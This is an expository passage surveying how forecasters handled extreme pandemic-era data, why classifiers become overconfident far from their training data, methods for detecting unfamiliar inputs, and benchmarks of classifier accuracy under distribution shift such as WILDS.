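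Dropping the pandemic months was a tolerable substitute for using scale factors when estimating the coefficients. Lenza and Primiceri's data ran from December 1988 to May 2020, about 380 months. When they treated the last three months as ordinary, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew without limit. When they used the scale factors, the effects were similar to those estimated from data ending in February 2020.

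The effect of dropping the pandemic months on forecast uncertainty is more contentious. Lenza and Primiceri also forecast consumption, employment and prices, taking the consensus forecast of unemployment as given. Dropping those months gave broadly similar central paths, with a slower rebound in consumption, but much narrower intervals. In 2020 they concluded that forecasts made without the pandemic data vastly underestimate uncertainty. In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that such forecasts "may underestimate uncertainty".

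The width of the 2020 forecast intervals depended on how fast the scale factor would decline after May, when the data ended. The prior centred on a 20% monthly decline in the factor's excess over 1, which takes a factor of 20 to about 16 in June and 2.3 a year after May. That was a reasonable guess, but there were no data yet to test it. Schorfheide and Song put the same scale factors into their own model and forecast from January and July 2021. The central forecasts were similar to those from dropping the extreme months, but the intervals were much wider, even wider than when they treated those months as ordinary data, because the estimated decline was too slow. They judged the GDP interval unreasonably wide.

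Dropping the extreme pandemic months from the data very probably made forecast intervals too narrow in mid-2020, when nobody knew how the pandemic would develop, but it may have been adequate by 2021. A few outcomes are not enough to judge how wide the intervals should have been, because calibration is measured by frequencies over many forecasts. An interval that allows for another shock will look too wide in any year without one.

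*Pandemic Priors* gives each pandemic month its own constant term, which can absorb some or all of what was unusual about that month. If the constants absorb everything, the result is the same as leaving those months out of the data. In the paper's application, the best setting discounts most of the information from the pandemic but keeps a little.

### Outliers within changing volatility

Lenza and Primiceri's method requires the forecaster to specify when the emergency began. That was easy in 2020, but a forecaster may want a model that can detect the next emergency automatically. Carriero and colleagues start from stochastic volatility, a standard method in which the size of the shocks drifts over time. The logarithm of the variance follows a random walk, so the model forecasts that volatility will stay at its current level, even after a sudden jump.

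The model then adds a second scale factor, which equals 1 in most months but occasionally takes a value between 2 and 20 for a single month. The preferred version also draws the shocks from a t distribution, which produces smaller outliers more often. The model estimates how much of a jump in volatility was temporary.

For payroll growth, the estimated size of a typical shock was below 10 in early 2020. With ordinary stochastic volatility, it rose to nearly 60 in April, and the forecasts carried that level forward. Adding the outlier terms raised the estimate to about 90, but its lasting part peaked at only about 12, so the forecast intervals for later months were much narrower.

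The central forecasts depended mainly on whether the model allowed volatility to change. With constant volatility, the median forecast for payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate, or roughly a further 11% of jobs lost in one month. With stochastic volatility it was −17.8%, and adding the outlier terms made it −20.1%. The outlier terms made little further difference because both of these models give less weight to months with large shocks, which limits their effect on the coefficients.

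Carriero and colleagues also tested a stricter form of dropping, in which they treated a value as missing if it was more than five interquartile ranges from its series median. They did this both in the estimation and at the forecast's starting point, which avoids the problem in Schorfheide and Song's May forecast. But the forecast intervals were mostly very narrow, because the method assumes that the forecaster knows which months are outliers and does not allow for new ones. The exceptions were the unemployment forecasts from September and December 2020, which had wider intervals than the outlier model's.

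Carriero and colleagues compared the models by summing the log of the probability density that each forecast gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper score that penalizes overconfidence heavily. A normally distributed forecast that misses by 10 standard deviations loses 50 points on one variable in one month. From March 2020 to February 2021, the model that treated outliers as missing scored about 950 points worse than ordinary stochastic volatility, while the models with outlier terms scored best. This supports the criticism that dropping extreme data understates uncertainty, but the evidence comes from very few months. Without March to June 2020, the outlier models scored about the same as ordinary stochastic volatility.

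Over the much longer period from 1975 to 2017, the preferred outlier model forecast modestly better than ordinary stochastic volatility. The extra terms were a disadvantage in quiet times, and the ordinary version fitted the calm years from 1985 to 2007 best.

### Machine learning forecasts

A more flexible model might have learned that the economy behaves differently in a crisis. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović tested this in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021), using UK data with 112 monthly indicators from 1998 onwards. They re-estimated every model each month and compared its squared errors with those of a simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past.

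Two of the methods, random forests and boosted trees, cannot predict beyond the range of past outcomes. A third, the macroeconomic random forest, uses trees to choose the coefficients of a small linear equation. The coefficients can differ between recessions and ordinary times, and the equation can produce values outside the historical range.

Total hours worked fell and rebounded by unprecedented amounts in 2020. For forecasts one month ahead, only the macroeconomic forests beat the simple autoregression, with squared errors 0.69 to 0.78 times as large. Their typical errors were therefore 12% to 17% smaller, which was a useful improvement, but they were still far from forecasting the collapse accurately. The other nonlinear methods had ratios of 1.05 to 1.5, and most linear models did even worse. A neural network can also predict values outside the range of past data, but it performed badly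 here. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that it lacked the explicit linear part that let the macroeconomic forests carry the shock into their forecasts.

Tree methods' inability to predict record values was harmless, and perhaps helpful, when the outcome stayed mild. Government support kept many people in their jobs, so UK employment and unemployment changed far less than hours worked. Ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, predicted a collapse in employment that never came. Plain random forests can't predict a record collapse, so they avoided this error, though they would also miss a real one. With suitably averaged inputs, they gave the best unemployment forecasts at all horizons and the best employment forecasts two and three months ahead.

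Forecasts of a housing price index failed in a different way. The only recession in the training data was that of 2008–09, when economic activity and house prices fell together, so most of the models predicted that house prices would collapse again in 2020. Linear models with many inputs had squared errors more than ten times the benchmark's. The models that did well relied mainly on the index's own recent values rather than on its link to the wider economy. An economist could have argued in advance that the fall in house prices was peculiar to 2008, but a model trained on one recession had no way to separate the effects of a recession from the effects of that particular one.

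These comparisons cover nine to eleven months, and a few spring months dominate the squared errors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also picked the best pandemic models after seeing the results, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method will forecast best in the next crisis.

### Noise, a burst of volatility, or a new relationship

How a forecaster should treat the pandemic months depends on how the pandemic affected the economy. If the April 2020 data carry no information about the model's coefficients, the forecaster can leave them out of the estimation. The job losses were real, unlike a faulty thermometer reading, but they may still be no help in estimating how unemployment usually responds to consumption. If the pandemic began a period of larger shocks, the old coefficients still apply, but the forecast intervals should be wider for as long as that period lasts. If the pandemic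 changed how the economy works (a concept shift), the old data are misleading and the new months should count for more.

Some economic relationships that models relied on stopped holding after March 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, adjusts its payroll figures with a model of how many businesses open and close. It found that the usual relation between openings and closures did not hold in April 2020, so it changed the model to use reported closures that it normally leaves out.

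Alternatively, the economy's normal relationships may have survived while a new cause acted alongside them. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) adds a measure of the pandemic to a VAR of unemployment and industrial production, so that the other coefficients don't have to account for lockdowns. Carriero and colleagues report that, with this measure included, the responses to other shocks look similar before and after the pandemic began. One could instead remove the pandemic's influence from each series before fitting the VAR, but *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) warns that this suppresses any effect of the economy on the pandemic, such as infections that spread when people return to work.

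Recent work still treats the pandemic as a special case. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) estimates its main parameters on data up to the end of 2019, then adds a separate Covid factor and a modified version of Lenza and Primiceri's scale factors. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) scores forecasts for 2020 and 2021 separately from those for normal times and for the global financial crisis. These choices show that the extreme months still cause problems, but neither choice tests which explanation was right.

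Schorfheide and Song's pre-pandemic coefficients worked well again from July 2020, which is the best evidence against a lasting change in US output and employment. The failure to predict the rise in inflation is harder to interpret, since either a changed relationship or a new shock would produce it. Forecasters in May 2020 had none of this evidence and had to decide from what they knew about the cause, such as how long governments would keep businesses closed and whether laid-off workers still had jobs to return to.

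## Classifiers that grow more confident far from their training data

Economic forecasters could see that the data for April 2020 were extreme. But when a classifier sorts thousands of images an hour, often nobody looks at them, so the probability it attaches to each answer may be the only warning that an image is unusual.

Suppose measurements from two equally common classes are normally distributed with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 2 in each class. For a measurement x, Bayes' rule gives log odds of 0.5x in favour of the class centred at 1. At x = 20 the log odds are 10, so that class gets a probability of 99.995%, although 20 is 9.5 standard deviations above its mean and 10.5 above the other class's mean.

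Now let the class centred at 1 have a variance of 1 and the class centred at −1 a variance of 4. The log odds become

log 2 − (x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/8,

which is positive only between about −0.24 and 3.57. Beyond 3.57 the answer flips to the class centred at −1. Its mean is further away, but its wider distribution produces large values more often. If both classes instead have Cauchy distributions with a scale of 2, the odds are (4 + (x + 1)²)/(4 + (x − 1)²), which return to 1 as x grows.

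The table gives the probability of the class centred at 1.

| Assumed distributions | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, both variances 4 | 73% | 92% | 99.995% |
| Normal, variances 1 and 4 | 79% | 6% | practically 0% |
| Cauchy, both scales 2 | 72% | 67% | 55% |

The three answers lie within seven percentage points of each other at x = 2, but at x = 20 they range from near-certainty of one class to near-certainty of the other. Only the assumed tails cause this difference.

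### Why ReLU networks become confident

In a neural network, the architecture takes the place of a tail assumption. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer gives each class k a score, fₖ(x), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(fₖ(x)) by the sum of exp(fₗ(x)) over all classes l. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes arbitrarily confident along almost every straight line leading away from the origin.

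The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the same units are on, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns of on and off units divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The path cannot leave a region and come back later, because convexity would place everything in between inside the region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the score of class k is αsₖ + aₖ, where sₖ is the slope along the path. If class k has the steepest slope, its probability is

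1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(sₖ − sₗ) + aₗ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over the other classes l. Every difference sₖ − sₗ is positive, so each term shrinks to zero as α grows and the probability approaches 1. The words "almost every" exclude directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. The theorem also requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

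With a single input variable, the network's log odds beyond its last bend are a straight line, as in the table's first row. The true log odds for the two Cauchy classes peak at x = 2.2 and then decline towards zero, so a network trained on those classes can't match them beyond its last bend. If the network learns the decline and continues it in a straight line, its log odds will cross zero and it will end up confident in the class centred at −1.

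Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, does not help here. It divides all the scores by a constant, so the network reaches the same confidence at a larger α. A radial basis function network avoids this problem because each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of them the bumps vanish, every score approaches zero, and the classes get equal probabilities. The theorem covers only ReLU and similar units, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that the outputs of a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also diverged on both sides of the data.

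Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Multiplying the images made them invalid, since pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to a bounded range. But when they clipped the pixel values of such images to this range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

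### Training on noise and allowing for uncertain weights

One remedy is to train the network on noise images and penalize confident predictions on them. Hein and colleagues strengthened this method by searching near each noise image for the version that produced the highest confidence, and penalizing confidence on that version. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, stayed at 76%. Training on noise evidently helped with images that look very different from the training photographs, but not with unfamiliar photographs of the same general kind. The problem described by the theorem also remained, although the median factor by which inputs had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to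 45.3.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead take account of uncertainty about the network's weights. Suppose the log odds are wx, and the data determine the slope w only up to a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The log odds at x then have mean 0.5x and standard deviation 0.25x, so the uncertainty grows as fast as the log odds themselves. Averaging the probability over all values of w gives log odds of approximately

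z = 0.5x / √(1 + (π/8)(0.25x)²).

As x grows, z levels off at 3.2, a probability of 96%. At x = 2, where data are plentiful, the probability falls only from 73% to 72%. Far from the data, almost any single value of w gives a near-certain answer, and the remaining doubt is whether the slope is positive or negative.

The cap therefore depends on how precisely the data determine the slope. With 25 times as much data, the standard deviation of w would be about 0.05 and z would level off at 16, which again makes the prediction practically certain. The calculation includes no check on whether either class could plausibly have produced x = 20.

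Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a cap of this kind exists for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. In practice they used a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights that is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. When a network that distinguishes two CIFAR-10 classes was given noise enlarged 100 times, the approximation reduced its average confidence from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%.

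The method also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. It doesn't change the predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same, but if the original confidence was close to the network's accuracy, the new confidence is far too low. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the width of the prior on the weights partly by rewarding low confidence on noise, which makes the method's success on enlarged noise less surprising.

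Their proof covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. On noise enlarged 2,000 times, treating the last layer as uncertain lowered the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left the MNIST network's at 99.9%. Treating all layers as uncertain reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

The gain was small for real images. A common measure of detection is the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. When Kristiadi and colleagues tested the ten-class CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 95.8% to 96.4%. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained network had an AUROC of only 85.0% on the same pair of data sets. Differences in the training procedure seem to matter far more here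 than the last-layer method.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs drift towards the best constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. If this holds, networks should rarely be confident on unfamiliar inputs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The test set's score was the average probability that this classifier gave to the right answer, from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly separable ones. As the score rose, the main network's predictions moved closer to the constant under all three loss functions tested.

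Some of the networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation grew as the inputs became less familiar, so the predictions did not simply shrink towards zero. The signals from unfamiliar inputs weaken because they lie mostly outside the few directions in the data to which the later layers respond strongly. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the internal signals from unfamiliar images cluster near zero.

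The evidence for text is weaker than for images. It comes from one set of Amazon reviews. Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so some of the drift may come from this selection.

One of the image tests was also a clear exception. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant if the images were blurred, but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

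The drift and the theorem about ReLU networks are compatible because they describe different changes to the input. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the input by α multiplies every score by α. If the scores of two classes originally differ by c, they differ by αc after scaling. Kang and colleagues found that c, which depends on the input's pattern, tends to be small for unfamiliar patterns, while Hein and colleagues let α grow without limit. If the two scores differ by 0.05 for an unfamiliar pattern, the network gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 51%. Enlarging the input 200 times raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.995%.

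Hein and colleagues' results show both effects. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 82.5% on noise in the normal range of brightness. Multiplying the pixel values of noise images by about eight typically raised the confidence to 99.9%. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of limited magnitude, a reasonable assumption for images.

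A network can still make confident errors when the size of its inputs is limited. Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to noise images that would increase the network's confidence, and they raised it to practically 100% without leaving the valid range. The drift is what usually happens with unfamiliar images, so an engineer who relies on it needs some reason to believe that the inputs will be typical and that nobody is choosing them to mislead the network.

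The architecture can limit the effect of α. Layer normalization rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies extremely wide networks trained with squared error. It proves that one layer with this normalization keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded, however far the input is from the data. In networks with no such layer, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. But a bounded score can still be large enough for a confident answer, so the result does not guarantee that a network will be cautious far from its training data.

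### When to abstain

Kang and colleagues' reward scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class with probability p has an average reward of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so abstaining is better whenever the most probable class has a probability below 80%.

As the images became less familiar, a network that predicted rewards abstained more often and, across four data sets, increasingly outperformed an ordinary classifier that always named its most probable class. A user could have applied the 80% threshold to the ordinary classifier's probabilities, but Kang and colleagues did this only for an idealized version whose probabilities they had first calibrated on the unfamiliar data. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of training target affects what a network does with unfamiliar images, but not that predicting rewards works better than a simple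 threshold. Kang and colleagues do not claim to have found the best method.

### Input density as an alarm

None of these methods models p(x). With a generative model, the user could check p(x) separately and reject any input whose density is below a threshold. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether this works for images. They mainly used flow models, which transform an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps and can therefore calculate the image's density exactly.

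Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. They report densities in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test photographs and 2.389 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number image had a density about 2 to the power 3,300 times that of a typical photograph. An alarm that flags low densities would have missed the house numbers.

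The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging the densities of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had even higher densities than house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

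Part of the explanation is the variance of the data. If a normal model has mean m and variance σ², its average log density on data with mean m and variance v is −v/(2σ²) plus a constant, so it is higher when v is smaller, whatever the data represent. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their variance is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this argument for a restricted type of flow model. By this argument, making photographs greyer should increase their density, and they found that it did.

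A model may also rarely produce the inputs to which it assigns the highest density. With 3,072 independent standard normal values, the density is highest when all of them are zero. But the sum of their squares has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of 78, so the all-zero point's sum is 39 standard deviations below the mean. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell around the centre, called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether the density of new data is unusually high or unusually low compared with that of training data. This detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but a test based only on density cannot detect unfamiliar images whose densities are ordinary.

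In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out that a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny. For example, a density of 1,000 over a volume of one millionth gives a probability of 0.1%. They argue that this can happen when data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. Their method estimates the number of dimensions around each input and combines this estimate with the density. It matched or beat the best earlier results with the same generative models.

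These explanations overlap, and researchers have not settled on one. *Resultant* (2024) says the fundamental causes are unresolved. It also notes that differences in image complexity, another common explanation, cannot account for failures between data sets of similar complexity. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still treats the problem as needing a new correction, which it bases on entropy.

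Another problem is that density depends on how the input is measured. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has the same density, but the density of x² is highest near 0, so a density threshold on x² would treat large values as more suspicious. Changing the scale doesn't make an input more or less familiar, so a density threshold always depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

### Extreme value theory for unknown classes

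An alternative is to measure how far an input lies from each known class and use extreme value theory to decide when the distance is too large. Bendale and Boult did this in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) for inputs from classes absent in training. For each class, their method, OpenMax, averages the network's scores over the correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard distribution in extreme value theory, to the largest distances between those images' scores and the class average. If a new image is extreme by this standard, OpenMax lowers the scores of the most likely classes and moves the difference to an additional class, "unknown".

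This makes the tail assumption explicit, but the result depends on a shape that is hard to estimate from a few large values, as with the generalized Pareto distribution.

The fitted tail also describes only familiar images. It can help estimate how often the system will wrongly reject a familiar image, but not how often it will detect an unfamiliar one. The detection rate depends on where the network places unfamiliar images, and some may land close to the average of a known class.

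### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks suggest that no method reliably identifies when a classifier will fail. *ODP-Bench* (2025) uses 29 test sets and 1,444 trained models to compare ten methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data without the correct labels. The methods worked for some shifts in the data, such as artificial corruptions of images, but not across the more complex shifts found in real data.

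The choice of unfamiliar images also affects how good a detector appears. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in many ways unrelated to the objects shown. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its test images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs. This should make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing that the images come from another source.

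When the target is rare, most alarms can be false, as with the detectors for early cancerous growths. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Hein and colleagues' strengthened method rejected 88% of house numbers at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. If one input in 1,000 were a house number, fewer than 2% of the rejected inputs would be house numbers. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

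The training data may also be enough to determine the answer for an unfamiliar input. Rocha and colleagues studied a wave whose frequency changes with the distance from a central point. A model that recovered the exact formula could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions, while methods based on distance from the data marked them as the most uncertain. The example favours exact models because a simple formula generated the data, and nobody has such a formula for recognizing animals in photographs. But it shows that distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether those data determine the answer.

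In detection benchmarks, rejecting any image from another data set usually counts as a success, even if the classifier would have named the object correctly. A score like Kang and colleagues' reward scheme would give credit for the correct answer and penalize a wrong one more heavily than an abstention. However, using such a score requires collecting unfamiliar inputs and determining their correct labels.

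## New hospitals and new regions: testing classifiers under distribution shift

Some benchmarks pair unfamiliar inputs with correct labels to test whether a classifier still gives the right answer when an image comes from a new hospital or a later year. A classifier gets no credit for just recognizing that the image is unfamiliar. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten such data sets, with inputs ranging from photographs of wild animals to computer code.

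Each example in WILDS has an input x, an outcome y and a domain d, which is the group it came from, such as a hospital. If P_d is the distribution within domain d, the training distribution is a mixture,

p(x, y) = Σ q_d P_d(x, y),

where q_d is the share of the data from domain d. The test distribution has different shares. It may consist entirely of domains that were absent from training, or it may give much more weight to a domain that was rare. In the second case, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst.

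### Tumour slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small images cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour tissue. It does in half of the images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Koh and colleagues used three hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and a fifth for testing. They picked the fifth because its images looked the most distinctive. Earlier research had found that the main difference between hospitals' images was a slight variation in the colour of the stained tissue.

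Koh and colleagues trained ten networks in the standard way, by minimizing the average loss, and varied only the random seed. On average, the networks correctly classified 93.2% of held-back images from the training hospitals, but 84.9% of images from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole 23-point gap. The held-back images came from the same 30 slides as the training images, so the networks had already trained on tissue from those slides. The fifth hospital's slides might also be harder to classify. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a rise of about three times the standard error of the difference. The nine slides were new to the networks in both cases, so most of the gain probably came from familiarity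 with the hospital. A single slide is little data, so the gain may well underestimate the effect of the shift.

Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some networks did well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them using data from the first four. A buyer who tests a single network at one outside hospital therefore learns little about how it will do at another.

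### Satellite images from later years

The second data set, FMoW, contains satellite images from over 200 countries, and the task is to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. Koh and colleagues trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, used images from 2013 to 2016 to choose settings, and tested on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. All five regions of the world appear in both the training and test data, but Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the others.

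Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on held-back images from the training years to 53.0% on the later images. The table gives the accuracy for each region.

| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |

The classifier's accuracy in Africa was among the highest of any region in the training years and by far the lowest afterwards. Testing only for differences between regions, or only for a decline in average accuracy over time, would have missed this. A shortage of training images can't fully explain the drop, since Oceania has few images too. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may differ more from the regions with plenty of data and may have changed more over the period. Label shift may also contribute, because the mix of building types in Africa is very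 different from the mix elsewhere. But Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change in the mix over time, so label shift alone doesn't explain why the classifier did well on the earlier African images.

When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with later ones, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. The 48.6% is a fairer baseline than the 58.3% for the worst region in the training years, because it uses the same test images as the 32.3%. Against this baseline, the shift lowers accuracy by about 16 points instead of 26. The other ten points may be because the later images are harder.

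These gaps don't show how much accuracy a classifier typically loses in a new place, because Koh and colleagues selected data sets with large drops and left out several where the drop was small or had another cause. For one data set they left out, they trained models to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police would have a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, but training a model specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. They concluded that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

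### Attempts to close the gap

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for shifted data. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the network's internal signals, IRM penalizes signals for which the best final classifier differs between domains, and Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst domain. None beat standard training on Camelyon17 or FMoW.

Later methods have done much better on Camelyon17. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects published results, lists a best accuracy of 95.4%, from July 2024. Standard training with "targeted augmentation", which alters the training images in ways that hospitals are expected to differ, reaches 92.1%. Several more general methods score between 75% and 77%. These results may not be strictly comparable, since the official leaderboard has separate tracks for methods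 with and without colour-specific techniques. But they suggest that knowing what will change helps a lot. An engineer who knows that stain colours vary can vary them during training, so that the training images include colours like those of a new hospital.

Nobody has an equally simple description of how land use in Africa changed after 2013. Wizwand lists two best results for FMoW, 46.4% and 34.6%, on what appear to be versions of the same worst-region test. Both are below the 48.6% that Koh and colleagues obtained by training on later images.

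A classifier can also adapt to new images that have no labels. In self-learning, for example, it continues to train on its own predictions for those images. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this helped on Camelyon17 but not on FMoW, where the shift is more varied. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* tested a wider range of methods that use unlabelled data and found limited success. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) reports that standard training had a higher average accuracy on FMoW than every specialized method except the paper's own.

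### Accuracy on the line

If specialized methods rarely help, a simpler strategy is to improve accuracy on familiar data and hope that the improvement carries over. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often does. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with accuracy on shifted data for FMoW, a wildlife data set from WILDS, and variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The relation held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. A line fitted to other models' results could therefore be used to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data well from its accuracy on familiar data.

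A small example shows how such a line can arise. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed features with equal noise in every direction, and a linear classifier places its boundary midway between the class means. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance from either mean to the boundary, in standard deviations. If the noise doubles in every direction, s halves for every such classifier. Accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1% for a classifier that starts at s = 2, and from 84.1% to 69.1% for one that starts at s = 1. If we plot each classifier's s after the shift against its s before, all the points lie on one line, and classifiers that were more accurate before the shift remain more accurate after it.

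Classifiers may no longer fall on one line if the noise changes in only some directions. Suppose one classifier relies only on the first feature and another only on the second, and both have s = 2, so both are 97.7% accurate on familiar data. If the noise in the second feature becomes four times as large, the first classifier's accuracy stays at 97.7% and the second's drops to 69.1%. Miller and colleagues propose a Gaussian model of this general kind, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the data.

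They also report exceptions, with a weaker correlation on Camelyon17 and for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Koh and colleagues found large differences between random seeds on Camelyon17, which is consistent with the weaker correlation there.

The line also sets a stricter standard for new methods. A method that raises accuracy on shifted data may only have produced a better classifier in general. To show "effective robustness", the classifier has to be more accurate on shifted data than other models with the same accuracy on familiar data.

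### Efficiency and shortcuts

Generative classifiers learn what the inputs in each class look like, which might help them under distribution shift, but the older theory offers only limited support for this. *The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis* (Efron, 1975) compares logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Both fit a straight boundary between classes, and LDA, the generative method, does this by fitting a normal distribution to each class, with the same covariance for both. If the classes really are normal with equal covariance, logistic regression typically needs one and a half to two times as many examples as LDA for the same precision. However, like Ng and Jordan's comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression, Efron's covers only test cases from the training distribution.

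Li and colleagues give a different reason to expect an advantage, based on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. A discriminative network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, the slope with respect to the log odds has size 1 − p. Once the shortcut raises p from 50% to 99%, the slope is only a fiftieth of its earlier size, so those examples do little to train the network to recognize the bird's shape.

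A generative classifier has to learn the bird as well as the background, because its training rewards it for predicting every part of the image. It may still use the background to classify.

### Generative classifiers on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues used diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model, which predicts each word or part of a word from those before it, for text. They put a marker for the class at the start of each training text. To classify a new text x, the model adds up

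log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

for each candidate class y, and the class with the highest total wins. They tuned all classifiers on familiar data only, without information about the shift, on the grounds that an engineer rarely knows what will change.

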